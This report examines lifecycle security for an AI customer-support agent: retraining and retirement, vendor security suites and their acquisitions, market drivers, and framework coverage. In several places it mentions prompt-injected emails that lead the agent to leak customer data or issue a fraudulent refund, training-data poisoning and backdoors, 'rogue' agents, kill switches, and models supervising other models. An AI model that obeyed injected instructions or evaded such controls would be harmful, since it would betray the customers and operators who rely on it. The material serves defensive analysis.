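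The integrator can use the trace IDs to mark all 212 affected runs and have its training software reject them. In case other attacks are discovered later, it also needs to record which conversations went into each version of the model. The Coalition for Secure AI calls this tracking essential, and ETSI requires developers to repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to feedback.

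The integrator can also limit how much any one source contributes. It could accept at most five conversations from one customer, hold new ones back for a month in case of a complaint, and ignore ratings from accounts with no purchases. Fraudsters with many real accounts could still get past these limits, so the integrator should run the attack tests on the retrained model, as with any other update.

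The same guide suggests using material from incidents in later training to teach the model to resist similar attacks. This can work if the stranger's email is paired with a correct reply, but including the original reply would teach the model to repeat the mistake, so the two collections have to stay separate.

### Retirement

Suppose the retailer replaces the support agent with another company's product after three years. The old agent stops answering emails immediately, but its keys, data and model files remain until someone removes them.

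The retailer should first cancel every credential the agent had, including its access to the parcel tracker, because one overlooked credential can be enough to let an intruder in, as happened at LiteLLM in October. It should also watch for attempts to use the cancelled credentials, since an attempt a month later could come from a forgotten program or a thief.

Customers' details are scattered across the agent's memory, logs, search indexes and backups, and possibly the model itself. Batzolis and colleagues note that old weights may contain data that someone can extract. A language model can sometimes repeat passages from its training text, so a model trained on support emails needs the same care as the emails. The integrator's version of the model runs on the provider's servers, so the integrator has to ask the provider to delete it and to confirm in writing that the backups are gone too.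 If the integrator stores files encrypted, it can make every copy unreadable at once by destroying the encryption key.

The retailer may need to keep payment records for tax purposes and logs for an unresolved fraud case. It should move these to a separate archive with a deletion date. ETSI asks for secure deletion of "applicable" data, so someone has to decide which data that includes.

Programs often download a model using its publisher's account name and the model's name. If the publisher closes the account and the library lets someone else register the account name, an attacker can upload a malicious model under the old name, and any program that still uses that name will download the attacker's file. Batzolis and colleagues list this among the risks of retirement but give no example of it happening.

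A publisher can prevent this by keeping the account open and replacing the model with a notice. The integrator, which downloaded its email-sorting model from such a library, can protect itself by keeping its own copy, or by accepting only a file whose hash matches the one it recorded when it first checked the model. Domain names carry a similar risk. If the parcel-tracking company closes and its domain lapses, a stranger could buy the domain and offer tools to every agent that still connects to it.

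## What do vendors sell as end-to-end AI security?

Companies that advertise end-to-end AI security mostly sell bundles of six kinds of tool, which find an organisation's AI systems, check their settings, scan their components, attack them in tests, filter their traffic and control their access. The bundles cover building and running an agent fairly well, but they offer little for training data and hardly anything for retiring a system. Large security companies got many of the tools by buying start-ups between 2024 and 2026, so two tools with the same brand name may not work together.

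### The usual parts of a suite

If the retailer bought a full suite for its support agent, the parts would do roughly this:

- **Discovery and inventory:** list the agents, models and connections in use, including any that nobody reported to the security team ("shadow AI"). The software might find a second agent that someone in marketing set up on a laptop.
- **AI security posture management (AI-SPM):** report insecure settings, such as a log of customer emails that every employee can open.
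- **Component scanning:** check model files, packages and tools before anyone uses them.
- **Automated red-teaming:** send the agent a large number of attacks and report which ones work.
- **Gateway and runtime protection:** inspect prompts, replies and tool calls while the agent runs, and block the bad ones.
- **Agent identity:** give the agent its own identity and only the access that its task needs.

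AI-SPM adapts an older kind of product that looks for insecure settings in cloud accounts. The customer lets the software read its cloud accounts and AI platforms, and the software lists the models, agents and datasets there, compares their settings with a set of rules and reports the differences. It could show the retailer that the agent's database credential opens every customer's record, or that someone has switched off the injection filter. It can't show whether a particular email will fool the model, because no setting records that.

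A posture tool also can check only the platforms it is connected to. A tool connected to LiteLLM's experimental agent platform could have flagged the owner's token in the settings months before the October 2026 attack, but someone would still have had to act on the warning.

Product names are a poor guide to what a suite contains, so buyers do better to compare functions. The product page for Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS suite lists seven modules, one of which the company has already renamed. *AI Runtime Security*, part of the suite's documentation, describes an "AI Inventory" that is not among the seven.

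### What makes several tools one system

Tools work as one system when they share a record of each agent and pass results to one another. For the support agent, that could go as follows:

1. The discovery software finds the agent and creates a record of its model, tools and credentials.
2. The AI-SPM software adds a warning that the database credential opens every customer's record.
3. The red-teaming tool reads the record, so it knows what to attack. It gets the agent to reveal another customer's address.
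4. The suite turns this finding into a runtime rule: the agent may open only the record of the customer who wrote in.
5. The red-teaming tool repeats the attack and confirms that the rule stops it.
6. A month later, the integrator connects a new tool. The record changes, and the change starts a new round of tests.

If the tools share a brand but aren't integrated, the customer's staff have to connect them. The agent may appear under three names in three lists, and someone has to copy the test result from one tool into the rules of another. The red-teaming tool will still find the leak, but someone has to remember to fix it and retest.

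Prisma AIRS partly connects testing to operation. Since January 2026, its red-teaming reports have included recommended security profiles, which are sets of rules for the runtime protection. According to Palo Alto Networks' *AI Red Teaming*, the customer then creates the profiles and attaches them to the right systems by hand. This manual step may be an advantage, since a rule that went live automatically could block legitimate refunds.

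Microsoft has connected its code scanner to Microsoft Defender so that programmers get information about the running system. When the scanner finds a flaw, Defender adds details such as whether the program is exposed to the internet and how sensitive its data is. Programmers can then fix the most dangerous flaws first.

A buyer can check for this kind of connection during a trial. The integrator could connect a copy of the support agent, give it a harmless new tool, and see whether the inventory, the posture report and the gateway all pick up the change without anyone typing it in.

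### Palo Alto Networks, Cisco and CrowdStrike

Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS has the widest range of the suites compared here. Version 2.0 came out on 28 October 2025 with agent discovery, runtime protection, model scanning and a red-teaming tool with more than 500 attacks (Palo Alto Networks, 2025). Version 3.0, released on 23 March 2026, extended discovery to agents on employees' own computers and added red-teaming attacks designed for agents (Palo Alto Networks, *Delivering end-to-end discovery, risk assessment and protection across the agentic lifecycle*, 2026). The gateway for agents was then only in limited preview. The company announced its general availability in July, after buying Portkey, a gateway business (Palo Alto Networks, *Announcing General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway*, 2026).

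Palo Alto Networks says the model scanner in version 2.0 can detect data poisoning and backdoors. That claim deserves scepticism because the announcement gives no detection rate. Backdoors are hard to find because they stay hidden until the trigger appears. A scanner may recognise some kinds of tampering, especially when an attacker has altered the model's structure, but a clean result would not rule out poisoned training data.

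Cisco's newest product, Zero Trust Access for AI Agents, gives an agent permissions for a particular task instead of the long-lived credentials that people often have, according to *The 10 Hottest AI Security Tools Of 2026* (Alspach, 2026), a list in the trade publication CRN. Cisco's technology chief, Tom Gillis, told Alspach that the aim is to move from "access control to action control". The difference matters for the refund agent, which needs access to the payment service but only for certain payments.

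In January 2025, Cisco launched AI Defense, which tests models and filters their traffic. It uses technology from Cisco's purchase of Robust Intelligence. Cisco plans to put its more recent purchase, Astrix, into three other products: Identity Intelligence, Secure Access and Duo. A customer who wants the whole range therefore needs to find out which functions come with which product.

CrowdStrike introduced Falcon Guardian in September 2026. The company already sells software that monitors what programs do on employees' computers, and Falcon Guardian links that activity to the instructions an AI agent received. If a coding agent starts deleting files, an investigator can look up the prompt that led to it. The suite also discovers agents, gives them identities that other systems can verify, and blocks malicious packages before their code runs.

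CrowdStrike advertises all this as security for the "agentic AI lifecycle", but on the same page it promises protection "from deployment to runtime", which leaves out most of development and all of retirement. It also marks some functions as coming soon, including software that learns each agent's normal behaviour and flags departures from it. Alspach reports that CrowdStrike's product chief, AJ Shipley, described the kill switch to reporters in November as more than a "blunt-force instrument". But the version that targets one type of agent is not yet available.

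### Microsoft's announcements of June 2026

On 2 June 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced a set of tools under three headings: code, agents and models. Much of the part on code concerns using AI to find flaws in ordinary software, which is different from securing an AI system.

The announcement is more helpful than most because it gives the status of nearly every feature. On the day, customers could get:

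- a toolkit for building access controls and monitoring into agents (the Agent 365 SDK)
- isolated cloud computers for agents to run on (Windows 365 for Agents)
- warnings to developers when an agent reveals sensitive data during testing

Model scanning was in preview, as was a filter that removes sensitive data from prompts before the model processes them. Several functions for agents on employees' computers were "coming soon", including investigation of what those agents did and a full log of their activity. The announcement is unclear about the status of Windows 365 for Agents. It calls the product generally available but ends the passage with "These new capabilities are now in early preview", which probably refers to other features described there.

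Microsoft's agent registry is a good example of a shared inventory. It combines what three Microsoft products find on a company's computers and recognises more than 20 types of local agent and MCP server. Staff can use one of those products to block common ways of running OpenClaw, an open-source agent that many people install on their own machines. The retailer would benefit most if its staff already used Microsoft's management software, because the registry depends on it to find agents.

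### Products for coding agents

Some vendors sell suites only for agents that write software. Cycode (2026) announced one on 23 March for what it calls the "Agentic Development Lifecycle". The suite finds the AI models and tools that programmers use, enforces rules about them, and checks prompts and AI-written code as the agent works. Another component coordinates Cycode's own agents, which look for vulnerabilities and fix them.

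Snyk's equivalent, Evo Agentic Development Security, controls which tools a coding agent may use, what it does while running and what code it produces. Snyk set its general release for 29 June, according to SC Media's *Snyk launches Evo Agentic Development Security to govern AI coding agents* (2026). It differs from an ordinary code scanner mainly because it acts while the agent is working. A scanner reads code after it is written, and by then the agent may already have installed a malicious package or sent a password to an outside server.

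Snyk's own usage data gives some idea of what there is to control. More than half of the developers had MCP servers installed, and 43% used several AI coding tools at once. One in 12 of those with MCP servers had a critical security issue, though SC Media does not report what counts as "critical". These figures describe Snyk's users, who may differ from other developers.

For the support agent, a product like this would protect the integrator's programmers and the code they write, but it would do nothing about a hidden instruction in a customer's email. A company could buy "lifecycle" security from both Cycode and CrowdStrike and get two products that overlap only slightly.

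### Which stages the products cover

In the table, "available" means customers can already get the function. "Announced" covers previews, functions coming soon, and new products whose general release the company has not confirmed. "Not covered" means the company does not advertise the function for the product. A vendor may not advertise every function, so a buyer should ask before ruling one out.

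| Product | Training data | Other development work | Deployment | Operation | Retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palo Alto Networks Prisma AIRS | Available: shows which data the customer's AI uses | Available: model scanning, red-teaming | Available: posture management, agent identity | Available: runtime protection, gateway | Not covered |
| Cisco (AI Defense, Zero Trust Access, Astrix) | Not covered | Available: model testing | Announced: permissions for each task | Available: traffic filtering | Announced: removal of agents' credentials |
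| CrowdStrike Falcon Guardian | Not covered | Available: blocking of malicious packages | Available: discovery, agent identity | Available: kill switch by model. Announced: detection of unusual behaviour | Not covered |
| Microsoft, June 2026 | Not covered | Available: agent toolkit, data warnings in testing. Announced: model scanning | Available: isolated computers for agents | Announced: prompt filter, activity log | Not covered |
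| Cycode (coding agents) | Not covered | Announced: checks on AI-written code | Announced: rules on models and tools | Announced: live checks on coding agents | Not covered |

Design has no column because its main decisions, such as whether the agent needs to issue refunds at all, belong to people.

Prisma AIRS is the only product in the table with an entry for training data, and its coverage is modest. Its posture management shows customers which data their AI systems use for training and who can access the deployed models. It also lists a model's components, including training datasets. For a model from outside, that list can be no better than the publisher's records, which often omit the datasets. None of the five companies advertises a way to detect that 300 of the retailer's old support emails came from a ring of fraudsters. The retailer would have to find that out from its own records.

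Vendors give retirement even less attention. Astrix comes closest to covering it, because it manages the credentials of agents and other programs from creation to "decommissioning", according to Techzine's *Cisco acquires Astrix Security to secure AI agents*. That would help the retailer cancel the agent's keys, but it would not delete the agent's data or model files.

Giving agents only short-lived access leaves few keys behind when they are retired. Apono, a start-up that the password-manager company 1Password bought in June 2026, creates an account or permission when an agent needs it for a task and removes it when the task ends. 1Password (2026) says Apono also compares what the agent does with what it was supposed to do, and narrows or withdraws its access if the two differ.

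1Password announced a related product, still in private testing, that releases a credential to a build system only when the system needs it. LiteLLM's build stored such credentials permanently before the March 2026 attack.

### How the companies assembled their suites

Most of the large suites include technology that the vendor bought. The buyers have confirmed every purchase in the table. The dates for Cisco's purchases are the announcement dates listed in its *Acquisitions by Year*.

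| Date | Buyer | Start-up | What the start-up added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 August 2024 (announced) | Cisco | Robust Intelligence | Protection for models from development to production |
| 22 July 2025 (completed) | Palo Alto Networks | Protect AI | Model scanning, posture management, red-teaming and runtime protection |
| 16 September 2025 (announced; completed by the end of the year) | Check Point | Lakera | Red-teaming and runtime protection |
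| 12 February 2026 (announced) | Check Point | Cyata | Discovery and control of agents |
| 9 April 2026 (announced) | Cisco | Galileo | Evaluation and monitoring of AI quality |
| 14 April 2026 (completed) | Palo Alto Networks | Koi | Security for agents on employees' computers |
| 4 May 2026 (announced) | Cisco | Astrix | Discovery of agents and control of their credentials |
| 29 May 2026 (completed) | Palo Alto Networks | Portkey | AI gateway |
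| 15 June 2026 (announced as complete) | 1Password | Apono | Temporary access for each task |

The 2024 and 2025 purchases mainly covered testing models and filtering their inputs and outputs. In 2026, buyers turned to agents and what they can access. SiliconANGLE's *SailPoint acquires AI agent security startup Entro for reported $200M* (2026) reports that SailPoint, which sells software for managing employees' access, announced a deal for the agent-security start-up Entro on the same day that 1Password announced one for Apono. CrowdStrike had similarly announced the purchase of Pangea in 2025 to cover what it called the "AI lifecycle", and later agreed to buy SGNL, whose software withdraws access to applications when circumstances change.

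Few of the acquisition prices are official. Check Point paid about $190 million in net cash for Lakera (Check Point, 2026). It did not give a separate price for Cyata, a company of about 20 people. Globes' *Check Point buys 3 Israeli startups for over $150m* describes Cyata as one of three purchases estimated at more than a combined $150 million. The price in SecurityWeek's *1Password Acquires Apono in Reported $250M-$300M Deal* is an estimate from the Israeli newspaper Calcalist.

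Sources differ on whether Cisco has completed its purchase of Astrix. On 4 May, Astrix's founders wrote that Cisco had announced an "intent to acquire" the company (Jackson and Gour, 2026, *A New Chapter*). CTech's *Cisco acquires AI security startup Astrix for $400 million* reports the purchase as complete. Cisco's list still marks a later deal, for WideField, as an intention but does not mark Astrix that way, which suggests that the Astrix deal has closed.

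Companies use "end-to-end" loosely, as the order of their purchases shows. When Check Point (2025) announced the Lakera deal, it said the purchase would give it a "full end-to-end AI security stack" for the whole AI lifecycle. Five months later, it bought Cyata to help deliver an end-to-end platform. Cyata added a way to find a company's agents, and a suite can't protect agents it can't find, so the September 2025 stack had a large gap. Palo Alto Networks similarly promised protection "across the entire AI lifecycle" when it completed the Protect AI deal, then bought Koi and Portkey within the following year.

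It takes time to integrate an acquired product into a suite. Palo Alto Networks announced that it had completed the integration of Protect AI about three months after buying the company. The Portkey gateway went on general sale as part of Prisma AIRS only six weeks after the Portkey deal closed. Palo Alto Networks (2026) planned to connect the gateway to its identity product, Idira, and its monitoring product, Chronosphere, but the quick launch doesn't show how well those connections work. Montenegro (2026), in *Can Palo Alto Networks Route the Agentic Future Through Portkey’s AI Gateway?*, asked whether the purchase would strengthen the platform or add complexity to an already large product range.

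A company can sell one technology in several ways. For example, Palo Alto Networks (2026) said it would build Koi into Prisma AIRS, use it for a new module in a separate security product, Cortex XDR, and keep selling it as a standalone product. A customer that already has Cortex XDR should check what it would gain by also buying Koi through Prisma AIRS.

In its small print, Palo Alto Networks' *Extends AI security leadership with comprehensive protection for the entire AI lifecycle* (2025) warns that unreleased features "may not be delivered when expected or at all" and tells customers to base their decisions on what is generally available. The retailer could follow that advice by writing the functions it needs into the contract and leaving anything marked "coming soon" out of the price.

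### Open-source alternatives

A company can put together much of a suite from free software. For the support agent, the integrator might use these:

| Part of a suite | Free options | What the integrator still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | An AIBOM in CycloneDX format for each system | Find the systems that nobody has listed |
| Component scanning | ModelScan, Fickling | Sort out the false alarms |
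| Red-teaming | AgentDojo, NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT | Write tests for the retailer's refund rules |
| Gateway | LiteLLM | Protect its keys and check its updates |

AI-SPM is harder to replace, because someone has to write and maintain a connection to every platform the company uses. For agent identity, the integrator can start with the access controls its cloud provider already offers.

The vendors of paid suites also publish some of the free tools. Cisco presented DefenseClaw at the RSAC security conference in March 2026. SC Media lists it among Cisco's new tools for agent security, and TechBriefly's *Cisco buys Astrix to secure AI agents* (2026) describes it as open source. ModelScan, from Protect AI, did badly in Ali and Case's comparison, but they did not test the paid scanner in Prisma AIRS, so their result does not show whether the paid version is better. A buyer could compare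 the two on the same set of known malicious files before paying.

Free tools take staff time, especially when a company has to make them work together. Raj Rajamani, chief executive of the start-up JetStream Security, told Alspach that many businesses have been trying to combine such tools themselves. JetStream sells a ready-made alternative, so Rajamani has a reason to stress the difficulty. An integrator with one support agent can probably manage with a few scripts and a shared list, but a company with fifty agents on several platforms would have to keep fifty lists up to date and watch for unlisted agents.

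## Why are vendors moving to end-to-end offerings?

The best explanation is that large security companies already preferred to sell each customer one broad platform, and AI gave them more to include in it. Vendors were advertising end-to-end AI security by August 2024, before the publicised attacks on agents, so those attacks did not start the move. The attacks probably did influence what vendors built in 2026. Standards and investors also encouraged the move, but there is less evidence that either was a main cause.

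### Did the products or the incidents come first?

If the well-known attacks had created the demand, the suites should have followed them. The first suites came earlier.

| Date | Event | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| June and November 2023 | Google publishes its Secure AI Framework (SAIF), and the NCSC and its partners publish their guidelines | Framework |
| August 2024 | Cisco announces the purchase of Robust Intelligence | Purchase |
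| April 2025 | Palo Alto Networks announces Prisma AIRS and the purchase of Protect AI | Product and purchase |
| June and July 2025 | EchoLeak becomes public, and an intruder tampers with Amazon Q | Incident |
| 23 March 2026 | Palo Alto Networks releases Prisma AIRS 3.0, with more protection for agents | Product |
| 24 March 2026 | Attackers upload malicious versions of LiteLLM | Incident |
| April to June 2026 | Large companies buy Koi, Astrix, Portkey and Apono | Purchase |
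| September to November 2026 | CrowdStrike introduces Falcon Guardian and its kill switch | Product |

In *Fortifying the Future of Security for AI* (2024), Cisco already promised to protect models "throughout their lifecycle", and the head of Robust Intelligence spoke of "end-to-end AI security". The announcement lists kinds of attack, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, but no incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Cisco snaps up AI model and data security startup Robust Intelligence* (2024) reports that Cisco had invested in Robust Intelligence about two years earlier.

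In April 2025, Palo Alto Networks (2025) gave similar reasons for buying Protect AI. In its launch note, *Deploy Bravely with Prisma AIRS*, the company offered to secure agents against tool misuse and memory tampering, two months before EchoLeak became public.

EchoLeak and the later cases came too late to have started the vendors' move to end-to-end offerings, but earlier security research could have. Specialists had demonstrated prompt injection well before 2025, including the Copilot flaw of February 2024, and the vendors clearly knew about it.

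The incidents fit better with the products of 2026, many of which give agents identities, limit individual actions or shut agents down. Alspach connects these products to the year's disclosures about "rogue" agents, but adds that many businesses were still struggling with the more routine problem of seeing how employees used AI. Agents also became much more common in 2026, and companies have little use for these controls until they have agents. The dates alone therefore can't separate the effect of the incidents from that of wider agent use.

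### Causes and sales arguments

Vendors' statements about incidents need some care, because an incident can help sell a product without being the reason it exists. Palo Alto Networks has provided one example of an incident used to sell a product and one of an incident that led to a product.

In Palo Alto Networks' *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 1 September, chief executive Nikesh Arora called the summer's rogue agents at AI companies a "wake-up call" and described the underlying identity problem as "the strategic imperative behind our Idira platform". But Idira is the renamed business of CyberArk. Palo Alto Networks had finished buying CyberArk months before the summer, so the rogue agents cannot have caused the purchase, though they may help to sell Idira.

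The other example is more convincing because the company did something new after an incident. On 18 November, Palo Alto Networks (2026) announced that it would pay $4.5 billion in shares for Applied Compute, which trains AI models for businesses. Arora said an incident involving an agent and Hugging Face "made us realize" that fixed rules could not cover everything an agent might do. The company therefore wanted to train models to supervise other models, and it needed people who could do that. The incident was probably one reason among several, however. *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Arora also hoped to earn money from customers' use of AI models, a business that could "dwarf" cybersecurity.

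Sales figures don't settle the question either. In November 2025, several months after EchoLeak and the Amazon Q attack, Palo Alto Networks reported only "early traction" for Prisma AIRS. The suite had more than 100 customers by February 2026, according to MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), and more than 300 by June, according to MarketBeat's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*. The company reported more than 800 in September and more than 1,000 in November.

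The slow start is slight evidence against the incidents as a cause, although it may also reflect how new the product was. The jump from 300 to 800 overlapped with the summer's rogue agents, but also with the launch of the Portkey gateway as part of the suite. In early June, Palo Alto Networks (2026) was already crediting its growth to customers' AI deployments and advances in the most capable models.

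### Agents without controls

The simplest explanation is that companies adopted AI faster than they learned to secure it. Palo Alto Networks (2025) said at the launch of Prisma AIRS 2.0 that 78% of organisations were transforming themselves with AI but only 6% had the guardrails to do so securely. In November 2026 it reported that traffic from agents on its network-access service had grown about ninefold in a year. Splunk's *The CISO Report* reports that 78% of security chiefs have created dedicated teams for AI agents.

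Palo Alto Networks and Cisco, which owns Splunk, both sell protection for agents. The 6% figure in particular depends on how guardrails were defined. BCG, a consulting firm, has less at stake. In March 2026, it and the research company GLG surveyed 302 security chiefs, who expected AI adoption to keep raising security spending for another one to two years. Their answers are evidence of larger budgets, but not of demand for any particular product.

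Vendors also say that security concerns are slowing AI adoption, which seems at odds with agents spreading out of control. CX Today's *Cisco to Acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-Focused Security Startup* reported that Cisco's customers had stalled new AI applications over security concerns. Lee Klarich, head of products and technology at Palo Alto Networks, told analysts in November 2026 that coding agents were the first to come into fairly common use and that most other agents were still in trials.

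Programmers can install a coding agent in minutes without asking anyone, so their employer needs to find the agents it already has. A retailer may spend months deciding whether to let an agent pay refunds, and it needs enough assurance to turn the agent on. These needs explain why both companies want to buy security products, but not why they would buy one suite for everything from model files to live traffic, since each has a fairly specific problem.

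### Standards and checklists

Standards are one reason vendors offer broad suites. The ETSI standard and the NCSC guidelines cover an AI system stage by stage, and a cautious buyer can turn their headings into a questionnaire for suppliers. If the retailer asked the integrator whether it checks models, tests the agent and monitors it in use, a suite would help the integrator answer yes to all three.

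Vendors use standards to sell their products. Cisco said in 2024 that Robust Intelligence's tests and detections all corresponded to standards such as OWASP's and MITRE ATLAS. Industry analysts may also favor vendors with broad offerings. *Generative AI Defense* (Care, 2025) compares products that protect applications "throughout their development and production cycles", and Microsoft hosts the comparison on its marketing website. A vendor with only one tool is likely to look weak in such a comparison.

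However, the standards are voluntary, and the EU's security duty for high-risk systems does not apply until December 2027. Buyers may even be thinking less about regulation than before. Software Strategies Blog reports that the research firm Gartner dropped regulatory volatility from its list of security trends in mid-2026 and added the supply chain of AI components.

The products also match the standards poorly. Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain a catalogue of 239 products for defending AI systems, sorted by what each protects and which security task it performs. Almost half protect the data that a running system handles, such as prompts and retrieved documents. Only nine help a customer respond to an incident, and two help with recovery. More than a quarter of the 48 combinations of asset and task have no product.

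If vendors had worked through a standard, their suites would cover more of the lifecycle, including retirement, which they mostly leave out. Zeltser attributes the gaps to products being concentrated where software can do most of the work, whereas response and recovery depend on people. Vendors may therefore have borrowed the word "lifecycle" from standards that had little effect on what they built.

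### Selling more to each customer

Palo Alto Networks calls its sales strategy "platformization". Under this strategy, a customer that bought only its firewalls would move its network security, monitoring and identity controls to the company too, usually replacing several competitors' products. Arora says the shift from firewalls to a platform began around 2019, well before the agent incidents, the lifecycle frameworks and the first purchases. This explanation therefore fits the timing best of the five.

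The strategy is also profitable. In November 2026, customers who had consolidated this way provided two thirds of the company's recurring revenue from its newer products. As a group, they were paying over 20% more than a year earlier.

Prisma AIRS is still a small part of this, having brought in nearly $170 million a year out of $9.73 billion, or less than 2%. In one $53 million contract from the summer, a payments company committed a "high-seven-figures" sum to Prisma AIRS, less than a fifth of the total. For now, the AI suite probably matters to Palo Alto Networks partly because it helps win and keep much larger contracts.

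Some of the extra spending may be unrelated to the bundle, because companies with growing security budgets may be more likely to choose a platform. Some buyers may also prefer a single supplier. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Palo Alto Networks Completes Acquisition of Protect AI*, a Palo Alto Networks executive says customers are asking for one partner to secure all their AI. The technology company Leidos agreed in Palo Alto Networks' announcement, but it was a strategic partner of both Palo Alto Networks and Protect AI, so its praise is weak evidence.

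Better evidence comes from advice that Gartner sells to vendors. In *Cross-Functional AI Risks Are Driving Security Purchase Decisions Well Beyond the CISO*, Heyman (2026) warns them that selling only to the head of security will fail, because other executives now share the decision. A suite is easier to sell to this group because it can include an inventory for the lawyers, a scanner for the developers and a gateway for the security team.

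### Does the AI label bring in money?

Investors clearly like AI security companies, but estimates of how much they invest vary enormously.

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| DataTribe | More than one in three deals | First large ("seed") rounds for US cybersecurity start-ups, July to September 2026 |
| PitchBook | 50.5% of deals | Venture investment in cybersecurity worldwide in 2025, counting "AI-native" companies |
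| Mike Privette | 9% of deals and 3% of the money | Cybersecurity funding over three years, counting both security for AI and AI for security |
| Momentum Cyber | More than $15 billion | Investment in AI security since 2022 |

The first figure comes from Zorz (2026), in *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals*, the third from Zeltser, and the others from PitchBook's *AI Propels Next Phase of Cybersecurity Investment* (2025) and Momentum Cyber's *The Capital Markets of AI in Cybersecurity* (2026). DataTribe's figure is the most relevant because most of the start-ups it counted are building ways to secure agents. Seed deals are small, though, and the number of cybersecurity seed deals had fallen for two quarters in a row. PitchBook's "AI-native" companies include many that use AI to defend ordinary systems rather than securing AI systems.

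PitchBook also found that AI companies in cybersecurity command higher valuations than others, so an established company has a reason to present itself as one. Cyera, which sells software that finds and protects sensitive data, raised $600 million in June 2026 at a valuation of $12 billion and another $400 million in September, according to *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026). Its chief executive explained the second round by saying that large companies need to trust what agents can see and do. Cyera had also changed what it sells, not just how it presents itself. In July it agreed to buy Oasis Security in a deal valued at $1 billion, which brought it agent security.

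MarketWatch's *Palo Alto Networks' stock soars* (2026) reports that the company's shares had risen 86% by mid-November. But the article attributes the rise mostly to attackers' use of AI, so it is weak evidence of how investors view products like Prisma AIRS.

The label is also a poor explanation for end-to-end suites in particular, because a start-up with one good tool for checking agents' permissions can use the label just as well. Investors may still contribute to the shift indirectly by funding dozens of small companies that need a buyer. Arora told analysts that Palo Alto Networks can look over 40 or 50 funded companies in a category and buy one that "had the strategy right".

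### Which products may disappear into others

Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects many of these tools to stop being separate products. Interviewed in *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), Care compares AI security with the early market for payment fraud detection. Companies used to buy one tool to recognise a customer's device, another to apply rules and perhaps a third to study behaviour. These tools became a proper market when buyers wanted to combine their signals and decide whether to approve a transaction while it was happening.

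| Kind of tool | Care's forecast |
|---|---|
| Model scanning, AIBOMs and most posture management | Features of cloud security, data security or software development platforms |
| Separate prompt-injection detectors | Part of gateways and of model providers' own guardrails |
| Decisions about what an agent may do, made while it runs and based on whom it acts for | A lasting product category |

The reasoning makes sense for the support agent. The integrator scans its email-sorting model before use and again when the model changes, so the scan fits into the software it already uses to build and release code. But the decision about a £900 refund comes up while the agent is working and depends on the customer, the order and the card, which a model scanner has no information about.

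Care's examples of consolidation don't fit the forecast neatly. Cisco bought Astrix, 1Password bought Apono and Check Point bought Cyata. All three start-ups control or manage agents' access, which is close to the category that Care expects to last. The category could survive even if most of the independent companies in it disappear. Zeltser reports that larger companies have already bought more than one in ten of the products in the catalogue.

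Breen's *‘Platformisation is a myth.’ According to Long Standing Cyber Analyst* quotes Richard Stiennon, an analyst at IT-Harvest, as predicting in May 2026 that there would be no separate AI security industry by the end of the year, because all security products would contain AI. That looks wrong, since Alspach still listed new products made specifically to secure AI in late November.

### One suite or several specialist tools?

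Stiennon also rejects the idea that customers are moving to platforms, saying "there's no platform that can do it all and there never will be". There are about 4,000 security vendors, and IT-Harvest was tracking 354 in AI security alone, including those that use AI to defend other systems. A suite therefore leaves out a lot of competing technology, though the number of vendors doesn't prove that customers want to buy from many of them.

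Specialist tools have two advantages. They let buyers choose each tool for its quality, which can vary widely between tools that claim to do the same job, as Ali and Case found with model scanners. A buyer who takes whatever scanner comes with a suite could get a weak one. Specialists can also offer new technology sooner. Arora told analysts that Palo Alto Networks can take one approach while the market takes another, and that it then buys a company that chose better. That company's customers would have had the technology first.

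The argument for suites is that their tools can share results. In November 2026, Arora argued that one vendor should find a customer's AI systems, collect their traffic and understand what the models are doing, but also said that "the end-to-end capability does not exist in the industry". A year earlier, Arora's company had promised "end-to-end protection across the entire AI application lifecycle". Buyers paying extra for a complete suite should check whether the version on offer provides that protection.

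The main long-term risk of a suite is lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes so expensive that the customer stays even if the product gets worse or the price rises. After three years, the retailer's agent inventory, refund rules, attack tests and logs could all be in one vendor's format. Arora's plan for Applied Compute would increase lock-in further, because one team would train both a customer's model and the model that supervises it, and the customer would have to replace both to leave. The supervising model would suit the application well, but it might miss the same problems its makers miss.

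A suite also concentrates access in one vendor. It may be able to read every prompt and hold credentials for many systems, so an intruder who compromised the vendor could reach much more than the attackers did through Trivy. Using five specialists limits what each one can reach but gives the customer five suppliers to check. A large platform may also buy any of them, so they may not stay independent.

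The integrator can reduce the risk of lock-in whichever option it chooses. It can keep its attack tests as ordinary files, store its AIBOM in an open format such as CycloneDX, and enforce the refund cap in the payment service as well as in the vendor's gateway. The contract should let the integrator export its logs and rules in a usable form, and end the agreement if another company buys the vendor and withdraws the product.

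## Is there evidence that lifecycle security works?

Experiments show that particular controls stop particular attacks, but no published study appears to show that a whole lifecycle programme reduces harm. Much of the available evidence addresses easier questions, such as whether a framework covers the known threats or whether companies have adopted its controls. A framework could cover every threat to the retailer's support agent without anyone following it, and the retailer could still pay £900 to a stranger even if it followed the framework exactly.

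### Do the frameworks cover the threats?

In March 2026, Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against their list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. For each threat, a framework got 1 point for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect guidance and 3 for a direct, specific remedy. The scale starts at 1, so a framework with nothing useful on any threat would still average 1. The researchers treated 2 as the minimum a user should expect.

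| Phase | Threats | Best framework | Its average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 56 | OWASP's agentic security project | 2.054 |
| Development | 28 | US Department of Defense toolkit for generative AI | 1.929 |
| Operation | 109 | US Department of Defense toolkit for generative AI | 1.651 |

Only OWASP's score for design reaches 2. OWASP offers at least moderate guidance on 65.3% of the threats and a direct remedy for 14.5%. Coverage is thinnest for problems that arise because an agent can respond differently to the same input. The NCSC guidelines did best on poisoned training data and user feedback, but they date from 2023 and don't cover how one agent should check whether to trust another.

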